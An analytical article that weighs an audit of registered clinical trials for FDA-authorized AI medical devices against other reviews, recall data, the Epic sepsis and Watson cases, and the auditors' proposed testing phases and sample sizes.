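Those 31 devices were concentrated among products that help doctors detect, diagnose or prioritize possible cancers. Biomedical Observer reports that 20 of the 43 such products (47%) had at least one of the two stronger kinds of testing, compared with 11 of the other 106 devices (10%). That is reassuring because a missed tumor is usually more serious than an imprecise measurement. But the other group probably includes software for planning radiation treatment, where mistakes can also be serious, since 57 of the 149 devices were in radiation oncology.

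Li and colleagues used a looser rule and got a higher figure, 27% of all devices. One of their examples is a test of how much measurements varied between operators, which doesn't show whether doctors make better decisions with the device.

### Why radiology has 33 in one count and three in the other

By June 2024, FDA documents described prospective testing for 33 radiology devices, or 4.6% of those examined. The audit, with a cutoff almost a year and a half later, linked only three radiology devices, or 0.3%, to a registered trial.

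The later cutoff makes the gap more puzzling, because FDA had authorized hundreds more radiology devices by then. At a rate of 4.6%, about 49 of the audit's 1,059 radiology devices would have had prospective testing.

Both counts can still be right. These invented radiology devices show how.

| What the company did | Prospective in a document review? | Linked trial in the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned ten volunteers to test a new scanner's image quality, without registering the study | Probably | No |
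| Ran software in the background on 500 new patients' scans, without registering the study | Yes | No |
| Registered the same study, but the NCT number isn't on the FDA page | Yes | No |
| Registered the same study, and the NCT number is on the FDA page | Yes | Yes |
| Registered a study of stored scans, with its NCT number on the FDA page | No | Yes |
| Tested new patients' scans, but the summary mentions only "500 clinical cases" | No | No |

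Registration is probably the most important difference, because companies may have tested many of the 33 devices in observational studies they didn't have to register. The audit would miss those studies even if its search worked perfectly.

Definitions could also account for a large part of the gap. Sivakumar and colleagues counted only 15 of the 33 devices as having both prospective and clinical testing. They considered the other 18 devices' testing prospective but not clinical. The scanner in the table's first row might be an example, and few companies would register a study like that as a trial. If all 18 are of this kind, the fairer comparison is 15 against three.

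That would leave at least 12 devices with prospective clinical testing but no linked trial. Either nobody registered those studies, which would be the kind of gap the auditors set out to measure, or the search missed the registrations, which would be a flaw in the audit's method.

Missing documents can't explain much. Sivakumar and colleagues lacked documents for only six of 723 radiology devices, and Li and colleagues for 20 of 1,247 devices of all kinds. The auditors probably lost a few dozen pages at most, unless their script was much worse at reading the documents. It may have been somewhat worse, since Li and colleagues also used software that reads text from images, and the audit article doesn't mention any such software.

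A bigger problem is that companies leave information out of the documents. The summaries that Li and colleagues collected averaged 11 pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. Companies often write these summaries themselves. FDA also produces its own decision summaries, which set out the evidence and the agency's reasoning, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that only 46 of the 903 devices had one. A company can easily describe a study in a short summary without giving the study's registration number.

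Someone could find out which explanation matters most by reading the summaries for the 33 devices. They would note what each study tested and look for an NCT number, then search the registry by company name if there wasn't one. This might take a few days.

### Is radiology really the weakest specialty?

The document reviews suggest a much smaller gap between radiology and other specialties than the audit's factor of 37. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with prospective studies across all specialties. If 33 of them were in radiology, as in the radiology review, the other 20 would be 9.5% of the 211 devices outside radiology, about twice radiology's 4.6%. The 10% that Li and colleagues report for all devices would instead put the rate outside radiology at about 28%, or six times radiology's. Both calculations are rough because they mix counts from teams that used different definitions.

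In the first calculation, the two methods diverge mainly in radiology. Outside radiology, the document rate is about the same as the audit's, where 10.4% of devices had a linked trial. Within radiology, the document rate is 16 times the audit's. This pattern supports the idea that differences in registration explain much of radiology's low rate in the audit. With the 28% figure, the rates outside radiology no longer match, but the gap between the methods would still be much larger in radiology.

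Cajas Ordóñez was probably right that radiology has little prospective evidence, but the 0.3% figure he gave AuntMinnie makes that evidence look scarcer than it is.

### Two teams, each with three devices

The audit and the benefit-risk study both found three devices tested on patient outcomes. This initially looks like strong confirmation because one team used registry records and the other used FDA summaries.

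| | Abulibdeh and colleagues | *Benefit-Risk Reporting* |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with patient outcomes | 3 of 1,357 (0.22%) | 3 of 691 (0.43%) |
| Authorizations covered | Through December 5, 2025 | September 1995 to July 2023 |
| Where the outcome had to appear | In the registry record of a linked trial | In the FDA summary |
| What counted | Survival, major illness, quality of life, ability to function and similar results | Patient outcomes "such as vital signs and overall survival" |
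| Did it have to be the primary endpoint? | Yes | No |

The benefit-risk study and the audit use different definitions, so the three devices in the study might not count in the audit. Vital signs include heart rate and blood pressure, which the auditors would normally class as surrogate endpoints. If all three devices reported vital signs, none would count in the audit. Conversely, a trial designed to measure hospitalizations could count in the audit before it had any results, while the company's FDA summary might not mention it.

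The two counts could also match by chance. If two teams each expected to find three devices on average, and their counts varied only by chance, they would get the same number about one time in six. Neither article's main text names its three devices, so they could be the same three or six different ones. The datasets published with both articles should make it possible to check.

The benefit-risk figure also has a problem. The researchers define clinical measures as patient outcomes, efficiency and cost, and report patient outcomes for three devices and efficiency for five. But when they compare older and newer devices, they count 33 that reported clinical outcomes, 28 cleared in or after 2021 and five earlier. That is 25 more than the eight in the first two groups. Cost analyses could in theory account for the difference, but it would be odd to find them in so many FDA summaries. The researchers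 may have used a broader definition for the comparison, in which case some of the extra devices might have evidence relevant to patients.

Both counts depend on what companies had told FDA, which is the strongest reason not to treat them as independent. Both teams would probably miss an outcome trial that a hospital started after a device went on sale, so the agreement between the counts doesn't show that such trials are rare.

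The two studies support the narrower claim that companies very rarely include evidence about patients' later health in the public documents behind an authorization. The benefit-risk team found this without requiring registration or a primary endpoint, so the auditors' strict rules can't be the only reason for their low count. Even the randomized trials in FDA summaries often measured something else. There were six such trials, but only three devices had reported patient outcomes, so at least three of the trials had none reported in the summary.

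Published research is more likely to contain what both counts missed. The benefit-risk team searched two indexes of medical literature, MEDLINE and Web of Science, for the names of devices, companies and institutions. They tried up to three searches for each device and checked that the articles analyzed its performance. They found peer-reviewed research on 272 of the 691 devices (39.4%), including 24 devices with ten or more articles.

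Abulibdeh and colleagues report a peer-reviewed publication for only 12 of 1,357 devices (0.9%). This figure counts only publications they could connect to a linked trial, but a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that more than 99% of AI devices have never appeared in a medical journal. Many of the articles on the 272 devices are probably about accuracy, and the benefit-risk team did not report how many measured patient outcomes.

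## Randomized trials of AI devices and what the linking method catches

For the audit, Abulibdeh and colleagues started with devices and looked for their trials. Other researchers start with published randomized trials and record what each tested, whether or not FDA has authorized the product. They have found many more trials than the audit did, including some that measured patients' health.

### What the trial reviews found

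*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited review, covers trials published between January 1, 2018, and November 14, 2023. The team searched three literature databases and an international trial registry, screened about 10,500 records, and kept 86 trials. The AI had to be more complex than a simple risk score and had to influence how a clinical team treated patients, which excluded studies that only ran software in the background.

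| Primary endpoint | Trials | Favorable result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 |
| Care management | 18 | 17 |
| Patient behavior and symptoms | 15 | 12 |
| Clinical decision making | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 86 | 70 |

The two middle categories contain most of the evidence about patients, but they don't match the audit's definition of a patient-centered outcome. The care management category includes a trial that measured how often patients needed acute care, which the auditors might accept. It also includes trials that measured time with blood sugar in a target range, which they would probably call a surrogate. The patient behavior and symptoms category includes pain after surgery, but also whether people with diabetes followed up on a referral. At most 33 of the 86 trials (38%) therefore had a patient-centered primary endpoint, and the true number is probably much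 lower.

The 81% success rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely and 54 of the studies were single-center trials. The median trial had 359 patients. The AI did not reliably save time either. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, 18 found a significant decrease and 13 found a significant increase.

The most recent large review covers only heart and circulatory disease. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) includes 31 randomized trials with about 1.69 million patients, found in a search updated in late April 2026. AI significantly improved the primary endpoint in 22 of the trials, but most of those endpoints were intermediate measures, such as how long a scan took to read. Only seven trials had a low risk of bias.

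A single British trial of AI stethoscopes accounts for 92% of the patients in the review's trials, so the patient total is a poor guide to the typical trial. Some of the other trials had fewer than 100 participants. In the British trial, making the stethoscopes available to general practices did not significantly change how many people received a new diagnosis of heart failure.

Ong and colleagues pooled trials of software that helps doctors interpret heart images and found that major cardiovascular events were 26% less common with the software than with routine care (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%). However, they rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome they pooled.

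Older reviews reported similar findings. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (2026) summarizes one that covered 39 randomized trials of AI tools. About three-quarters of the trials had positive results, but only a third reported how patients responded to treatment.

### How 86 trials and three devices can both be right

Many of the trials tested products that FDA has never authorized. Of the 86 trials in the 2024 review, 26 took place in China, and academic teams had developed 35 of the AI models. A hospital in Wuhan, for example, can test its own colonoscopy software on thousands of patients without seeking FDA authorization.

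Several trials can also test the same product. Medtronic, which sells the colonoscopy system GI Genius, accounted for six of the 86 trials. If all six tested that system, they would count as six trials but only one product.

The trials and the devices also come from different specialties. Gastroenterology accounts for 43% of the trials and radiology for 13%, whereas radiology accounts for 78% of the audit's devices. Han and colleagues offer a good explanation: a radiologist can read the same scan with and without AI, so a study can compare the two without randomizing anyone. A doctor who finds a polyp during a colonoscopy usually removes it, so nobody can repeat the examination under the same conditions, and researchers have to assign different patients to each method.

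Colonoscopy software is therefore unusually well tested, but it is a small part of the market. FDA's list has 12 entries from five companies under the product code for such software between April 2023 and September 2025. Even if all 12 had randomized trials, they would make up less than 1% of the audit's 1,357 devices.

Suppose that 30 of the 86 trials tested a total of 15 different FDA-authorized products. Then only about 1% of the audit's devices would have a randomized trial in the review, and fewer would have one with a patient-centered primary endpoint. The review's finding that dozens of trials exist would be compatible with the audit's finding that hardly any devices have an outcome trial. Han and colleagues themselves write that only a few of the nearly 300 AI devices the FDA had authorized by an earlier date had been tested in randomized trials.

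### Four devices with well-known trials

Transpara, HeartFlow, Viz.ai's stroke software and GI Genius all have prominent trials and are on the FDA device list, so they are good test cases for the audit's search.

Transpara scores mammograms for signs of breast cancer. In the MASAI trial, about 106,000 women in Sweden had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual practice there, or with Transpara's help. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk scores. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with Transpara and 1.76 without it. This showed that reading with Transpara was not meaningfully worse than the usual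 practice, but not that it was better.

HeartFlow estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The PRECISE trial, which Douglas and colleagues published in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2023, enrolled 2,103 people with chest pain in North America and Europe. Half received the usual tests. In the other half, people at very low risk could skip testing at first, and the rest had a CT scan, followed by a HeartFlow analysis if the scan showed a narrowing that might matter. The primary endpoint combined death, heart attack and catheterization (threading a tube into the heart's arteries) that found no serious blockage. Within a year, 4.2% of the group with access to HeartFlow had one of these, compared with 11.3% of the group given the usual tests.

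 Almost all of the difference came from unnecessary catheterizations. Deaths and heart attacks were rare and did not differ significantly between the groups.

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested Viz.ai's stroke software at four hospitals in the Houston area and published the results in *JAMA Neurology* in 2023. The hospitals switched the software on at different times, in random order, and the main analysis covered 243 patients. The primary endpoint, the time from a patient's arrival to the start of a procedure to remove the clot, fell by about 11 minutes. The company's study of stored scans had found a much larger lead of 51 minutes, but the two studies measured different things.

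GI Genius highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Repici and colleagues tested it on 685 patients in Italy and published the results in *Gastroenterology* in 2020. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the system and 40.4% when they didn't. In COLO-DETECT, a later trial of 2,032 people in England, doctors found an average of 1.56 adenomas per procedure with the system and 1.21 without it.

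Finding more adenomas doesn't necessarily prevent more cancers. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating AI in Clinical Practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 review, cites an analysis of 21 colonoscopy trials. In that analysis, AI helped doctors find more polyps, but not significantly more advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind.

| Product | Main trial | Primary endpoint | Likely category under the audit's rules |
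|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara | MASAI | Interval cancers | Surrogate, but debatable |
| HeartFlow | PRECISE | Death, heart attack or unnecessary catheterization | Patient-centered, but debatable |
| Viz.ai stroke software | Houston trial | Time to treatment | Process |
| GI Genius | Italian trial | Adenoma detection | Surrogate |

Even a perfect search might therefore have added only one or two of these products to the audit's count of three. PRECISE is the strongest candidate because its endpoint includes deaths and heart attacks, but the endpoint also counts unnecessary procedures, and the audit's rules don't cover that combination. PRECISE also tested a whole strategy for choosing tests, so its result can't be credited to HeartFlow alone.

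### Would the search have found them?

FDA authorized Viz.ai's stroke software in 2018, and the Houston trial began in 2021, so the original FDA document could not have cited the trial. The trial also appears to have been registered in 2023, after it ended. The auditors required prospective registration, so a strict reviewer would have excluded it anyway.

GI Genius is the easiest case because FDA relied on the Italian trial when it authorized the system through the De Novo route in 2021. But if the auditors skipped De Novo documents, they could have found the trial only through one of the system's later 510(k) clearances. FDA's list has three of those between May 2023 and July 2024.

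Transpara and HeartFlow were both on the market before their trials began, but both also have recent entries on FDA's list, from November 2024 for Transpara and July 2025 for HeartFlow. The documents for those entries could have cited the trials, MASAI for Transpara and PRECISE for HeartFlow. Whether they do has not been established, and a company applying to sell an updated version has more reason to describe tests of the update.

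In their tables, Abulibdeh and colleagues list no trials in the category for a single country outside the United States. Yet MASAI took place only in Sweden, and the two GI Genius trials only in Italy and England. Either the auditors did not link these trials, or they put them under "international" or "unknown". The first explanation seems more likely for MASAI, since Swedish researchers ran it and companies sponsored 32 of the 34 linked trials.

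The auditors also write that the three trials with patient-centered outcomes had modest sample sizes. That description fits MASAI poorly and PRECISE only slightly better, so neither is likely to be one of the three. PRECISE could still be among the other 31 if the auditors found it and classified its endpoint differently.

The audit's introduction cites MASAI's 2023 safety analysis as evidence that AI already helps radiologists read mammograms. But the audit doesn't mention that MASAI is a large randomized trial of an FDA-authorized product, or explain how its search and endpoint rules applied to the trial. Readers can check all four products against the NCT numbers in the audit's dataset.

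### Are interval cancers a patient-centered outcome?

Surrogate endpoints can be hard to separate from patient-centered ones, as MASAI shows. An interval cancer is a serious illness that a woman often discovers herself when she feels a lump, and it tends to be more aggressive than a cancer found at screening. On this view, having fewer interval cancers benefits patients, and the auditors count major illness as patient-centered.

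But an interval cancer is also usually a sign that screening missed something, so it counts in the standard calculation of accuracy. In MASAI, radiologists using Transpara found 338 cancers at screening and another 82 appeared before the next round, for a sensitivity of 80.5% (338 of 420). In the other group, screening found 262 cancers and 93 appeared later, for a sensitivity of 73.8%. The auditors class sensitivity as a surrogate, although it is calculated partly from the same 82 and 93 interval cancers.

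Researchers often use interval cancers only to measure accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that ran AI on 30,724 past screening examinations and combined interval cancers with those found at screening to test how well the software identified women with cancer. The screening was already over, so the AI could not have changed what happened to any of the women, and few people would call this a study of patient outcomes. In MASAI, by contrast, the AI affected who was called back for more tests, so it could change how many women later developed an interval cancer.

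It is also unclear how much the extra detection helped. The Transpara group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them did not help the women. Neither sensitivity nor the number of cancers found shows how many fall into each category. The interval cancer rate is more informative, but it does not show whether fewer women died.

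The auditors would probably have classified MASAI's endpoint as a surrogate. The title of the 2023 analysis calls the trial a "screening accuracy study", and the auditors' examples of major illness don't include interval cancers. That classification would be defensible, but it would put a trial of 106,000 women in the same category as a test of software on a few hundred stored scans.

### What a few cases can show

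The four products show that trials relevant to an FDA-authorized device can fall outside the audit's count for different reasons. The Houston trial came too late to be included in the original FDA document, and the Italian trial measured something the auditors don't count. Neither is evidence that the audit missed an outcome trial, but PRECISE might be, depending on how a reviewer treats its combined endpoint.

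TRANSFORM (NCT06112418), a trial that is still recruiting, may be a clearer example. It tests whether care guided by software from the company Cleerly prevents heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* describes a search for randomized trials of AI that measures plaque, the fatty deposits in the heart's arteries. No trial had reported clinical endpoints, and TRANSFORM was the only registered trial that met all the search criteria. Cleerly's software is on the FDA device list and the auditors accepted trials without results, so they should have counted TRANSFORM if an FDA page gave its number. But a trial planned for thousands of patients doesn't fit their description of the three either.

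That search also lends some support to the audit's main finding. The reviewers searched the literature and two trial registries rather than relying on FDA pages, and found no completed outcome trial for a whole group of heart products. Their review excluded studies that only estimated blood flow, so it doesn't conflict with PRECISE.

These examples can't show what share of outcome trials the audit missed, because they were chosen for being well known rather than at random. The search most easily finds small accuracy studies, which rarely become famous, so judging it by famous trials would probably understate how well it finds registered trials in general.

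Four cases would also be too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, even if they had been chosen at random. If the search had missed all four, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

A better test would start with the trials in the 2024 and 2026 reviews, more than 100 after allowing for overlap. For each trial, someone would identify the product, check whether it was on the FDA device list, and look for the trial's NCT number on the product's FDA pages. If 40 trials matched listed devices and the search would have found half of them, the estimate of the share it finds would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points. Some matches should be easy. For example, the British stethoscope trial used devices from Eko Health, which has several entries on the FDA list.

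Such a test would cover only published randomized trials, so it could not show how often the search misses trials that are unfinished or never published.

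## The authors' case for stricter testing

Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that untested AI devices endanger patients, that money and regulation discourage companies from testing them, and that FDA should demand more evidence. Their count of trials can't establish any of these claims. They rely on other teams' measurements as evidence of the danger, and they describe their account of the causes and their plan for reform as "interpretive contributions".

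### Recalls and missing validation

The auditors' most relevant evidence of danger is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which checked 950 AI devices against FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events.

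Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Timing probably explains part of this, because many AI devices were new, and a device cleared in January 2024 could have had only first-year recalls by November. But recalls still came early in an analysis that accounted for this. An estimated 3.4% of devices were recalled in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that.

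Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and specialty. This supports testing devices on patient data, but not specifically the prospective testing that the auditors want. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recall events if they had prospective validation, 1.9 if they had retrospective validation and 3.4 if they had none.

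The link may also have more to do with hardware than with testing. Ren and colleagues found a similar raw difference among 903 devices, with recalls for 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can have an electrical fault that no test of its algorithm would reveal. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware.

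When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the difference in recalls between devices with and without a clinical study shrank. For a typical radiology device with hardware, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Their model may understate the link between clinical studies and recalls because it also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported, and poor testing could lead to recalls through those problems.

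Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall software to fix an error before it hurts anyone, and a device that works as designed may never be recalled, even if it helps nobody. The auditors did not match recalls to the 1,357 devices, so they can't say whether the 34 with linked trials had fewer.

### Epic and Watson

The auditors also cite two well-known disappointments. The first is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

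About one in eight of those alerts was for a patient who had sepsis. Doctors had already given most of the patients with sepsis timely antibiotics, and the model identified only 183 who had not received them, or one for every 38 alerts. The 67% is the share of sepsis cases the model missed, not the share that went untreated, since doctors can recognize sepsis without an alert.

MedCity News (2021) reported Epic's objection that hospitals have to analyze and adjust the model before using it, and that the study had ignored this step. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*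 reports that outside tests of the model gave scores from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63 in Michigan's test.

The second example is Watson for Oncology, IBM software that recommended cancer treatments. The auditors report that its advice matched doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of gastric cancer cases in China. These figures are at the low end of the evidence. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review that covers 26 studies of Watson, reports agreement from 23% to 96%. The Danish test used only 31 virtual patients. About a third of the recommendations matched the hospital's practice, a third were somewhat similar, and a third were completely different.

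The rate of agreement also doesn't show whether the doctors or the software were right when they disagreed. South Korea's national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a STAT investigation republished by Scientific American. Doctors there could reject the advice for reasons unrelated to its medical quality. Software that always agreed with doctors would also not improve their decisions.

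### FDA had authorized neither product

The auditors write that hospitals abroad adopted Watson for Oncology "after FDA clearance". This appears to be wrong. Watson was considered at the time a reference tool under doctors' control, not a medical device, so it didn't need FDA's permission. Fierce Healthcare reported that IBM had pressed lawmakers to keep FDA from regulating Watson as a device. The resulting law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment, but only if the health professional can review the basis for the recommendation.

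FDA had not authorized Epic's model when the Michigan study came out in 2021, and the auditors don't say that it had. The agency first authorized an AI sepsis tool in 2024, when it granted a De Novo request from the company Prenosis. MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using other sepsis tools that FDA had not reviewed. In 2022, the agency clarified that it considers software a device if it gives a patient's risk of a condition. Before that, the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* argued that Epic's model met FDA's description of a device, but that Epic had little to fear because the agency did not intend "at this time to enforce compliance".

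Neither product passed FDA review and then failed, and a tougher standard for 510(k) clearance would not have affected either one. They are better evidence that hospitals should test software independently before relying on it, and perhaps that FDA should review more software.

A sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, which FDA cleared in April 2026, would better support the auditors' argument. Innolitics describes the evidence behind the clearance, and these figures from it are all measures of accuracy: in a study of 7,732 hospital encounters, the software flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases and correctly left 89.5% of the others unflagged, but only 11.7% of its individual flags were correct.

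Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval*, which probably concerns the same product, says that acting on the alerts can reduce sepsis deaths in the hospital by 18%. If that figure comes from comparing patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how busy the staff were.

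### Exports to poorer countries

The auditors call FDA clearance a "de facto passport" for selling AI devices abroad. They argue that many low- and middle-income countries can't assess AI themselves and rely on decisions made in richer ones. A device may then reach patients whose diseases, hospitals and medical records differ from those in its training data. The auditors want the World Health Organization to require local validation before these devices are used.

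This is plausible, but the audit has no data on how many of the 1,357 devices are sold abroad, or where. The auditors' main example is again Watson for Oncology, which reached hospitals in several countries, apparently without FDA clearance. The hospital in Denmark, which isn't a poor country, tested Watson, disliked the results and dropped it.

A better example is a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Scientific American. Patients there had the most to gain from expert advice, but nobody on staff was well placed to notice when Watson was wrong. A manager at the hospital's majority owner considered the system incredibly beneficial, but testing that claim would require following the patients.

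Rowe and colleagues compared the AI devices available in Australia and the United States. A similar comparison for several poorer countries would show how often FDA-authorized devices reach them, but not whether their regulators relied on the FDA's decision.

### Why companies might avoid outcome trials

The auditors' explanation begins with financial incentives. AI start-ups raise funds in short cycles, and investors value FDA clearance far more than evidence that patients benefit. Insurers then pay for cleared devices with or without that evidence.

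Suppose a start-up has enough cash for 18 months. It can test its software on stored scans in four months and expect the FDA's answer about five months later. An outcome trial would take three years, so the company would run out of money before getting a result. A richer company might hesitate to run one too, because once its device was on the market, a competitor could use it as a predicate without repeating the trial.

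Companies also risk a poor result when they run a trial. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist, told STAT that hospitals were already using Watson for Oncology, so a trial was unlikely to improve IBM's business, while a poor result would be "really bad news to the whole IBM". Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, disagreed that the company should have had to run one, pointing out that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers. That comparison works for products with an enormous and obvious effect, but the benefit of Watson's advice was much less obvious, given how often doctors disagreed with it.

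All of this is interpretation. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ranked the causes by importance. They say their data reflect these pressures, citing how few devices have prospective trials with patient-centered outcomes. But that shortage is what the pressures are supposed to explain, so it can't be the evidence for them.

One finding from the recall study fits the start-up explanation poorly. Private companies had reported no clinical validation for 40% of their recalled devices, while the figure was 77.7% for large, established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones. This is only a weak objection, because recalled devices are a small and unusual group. A better test would be to find an insurer that began requiring outcome evidence for one type of device and see whether companies started more trials.

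### Software that changes during a trial

The auditors also argue that a trial's results may be obsolete by the time it ends, because companies keep updating their software. Epic's model partly supports this argument. Epic released the first version in 2018, and the Michigan study appeared in 2021. Epic released a second version in 2022, and the first large independent test of it appeared in 2026.

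*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that test, which covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When the second version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

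A hospital that wanted independent evidence therefore had to wait three or four years for each version. But the older evidence was still useful. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version, while 95 were using the second.

Companies could also agree on rules for updates before a trial starts. FDA already lets a company describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan and then make them without a new authorization. The plan could also specify which changes are minor enough for an earlier trial to remain relevant.

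### The missing comparison group

The same shortage of outcome trials may exist among devices without AI. Most of those devices also reach the market through 510(k), and many of their makers face similar pressures. The auditors acknowledge that, without a comparison group, they can't tell whether the shortage is unique to AI. They still call it "uniquely pressing" for AI because FDA has authorized so many AI devices so quickly.

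Researchers could match each of the 1,357 devices with a non-AI device authorized in the same year and specialty, then run the same search. If about 34 of the matched devices had a linked trial, the shortage of trials would seem to result from how the United States regulates devices in general. It would matter just as much to patients, but it would be a reason to change the rules for all devices rather than write special ones for AI.

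The auditors' comparison with drugs is also too simple. They write that drugs and implantable devices can't reach patients without "proof of clinical impact". Drug companies do have to run clinical trials, but FDA approves many drugs based on surrogate endpoints, such as lower blood pressure. It also clears some implants through 510(k).

The auditors concede that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean FDA's oversight is poor, because the agency also has monitoring systems that are not public. They give manufacturers' reports and MAUDE, FDA's database of adverse events, as examples. The team told AuntMinnie that the lack of evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", but that clinicians can't read what is in these systems.

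They are wrong about MAUDE, which anyone can search. Ren and colleagues downloaded its files for their recall study and found reports on only 52 of 903 AI devices. The database's weakness is that it depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumor, there may be no report. Even complete reports of harm would not show how many patients a device had helped.

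### The three-stage proposal

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of testing, loosely modeled on drug development.

| Stage | When | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | Before clearance | Test the device on existing data from diverse patients and report their demographics |
| Phase 1 | Around clearance | Run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in normal care, with safety and usability endpoints |
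| Phase 2 | After clearance | Run an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centers, with planned subgroup analyses |

Phase 0 would probably be the easiest to introduce, since many companies already test their devices on stored patient data. Its mandatory demographic reporting would be a useful addition. But the auditors justify Phase 0 by noting that 97.5% of devices had no registered prospective trial, and requiring retrospective testing would not change that.

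The timing of Phase 1 is vague. "Around clearance" could mean that FDA would refuse to clear a device without the study, or that the company could finish it later. Separately, the auditors want FDA to require prospective trial registration before clearing any Class II or III AI device. That would cover every device on their list, since Rowe and colleagues found none in Class I. Registration alone would put little burden on companies, but some might never finish their trials. Requiring completed trials before clearance would effectively end the current 510(k) process for AI.

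The auditors also don't specify what would happen to a device whose maker skipped Phase 2. Lee and colleagues suggest that FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. The auditors do propose that insurers pay only for devices with demonstrated benefits, which would give companies a financial reason to run the trial even if FDA did not insist.

### Why 500 patients?

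The auditors write that a minimum of 500 is "not an arbitrary standard" because 73.5% of the 34 linked trials fell short of it, but this doesn't justify the figure. Even more trials would fall short of 5,000, and that wouldn't make 5,000 the right minimum. A good reason for a minimum would have to start from the question the study is meant to answer.

The auditors could have made a better argument for 500 patients in Phase 1, which is meant to check safety. A study of that size has a 92% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects one patient in 200, but only a 39% chance for a problem that affects one in 1,000. So 500 patients would be enough to reveal fairly common problems, provided that staff recognized them.

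The auditors also want trials large enough to compare groups of patients, and 500 patients is often far too few for that. If 5% of the 500 patients in a sepsis study have sepsis, there are 25 cases. If the software catches 20 of them, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 91%. A minority group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have two or three cases, too few to tell much about how well the software works for that group.

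### What a trial of 2,000 can detect

The auditors say that trials of at least 2,000 patients could detect differences in patient-centered outcomes across subgroups, but they don't show a calculation. The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is and how much the device changes it.

The table is based on 1,000 patients in each group, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the usual 5% significance level. The last column gives the sample size needed to detect the effect of a device that prevents one in five bad outcomes, which would be valuable.

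| Rate of bad outcomes without the device | Rate with the device that 1,000 per group can detect | Patients per group needed to detect a one-fifth reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | About 15% | About 1,450 |
| 10% | About 6.5% | About 3,200 |
| 5% | About 2.6% | About 6,700 |

A trial of 2,000 would therefore be too small to reliably detect a one-fifth reduction at any of these rates. If a device cut deaths from 5% to 4%, the trial would have about a 19% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Hospitals might then reject a device that saves one life per 100 patients.

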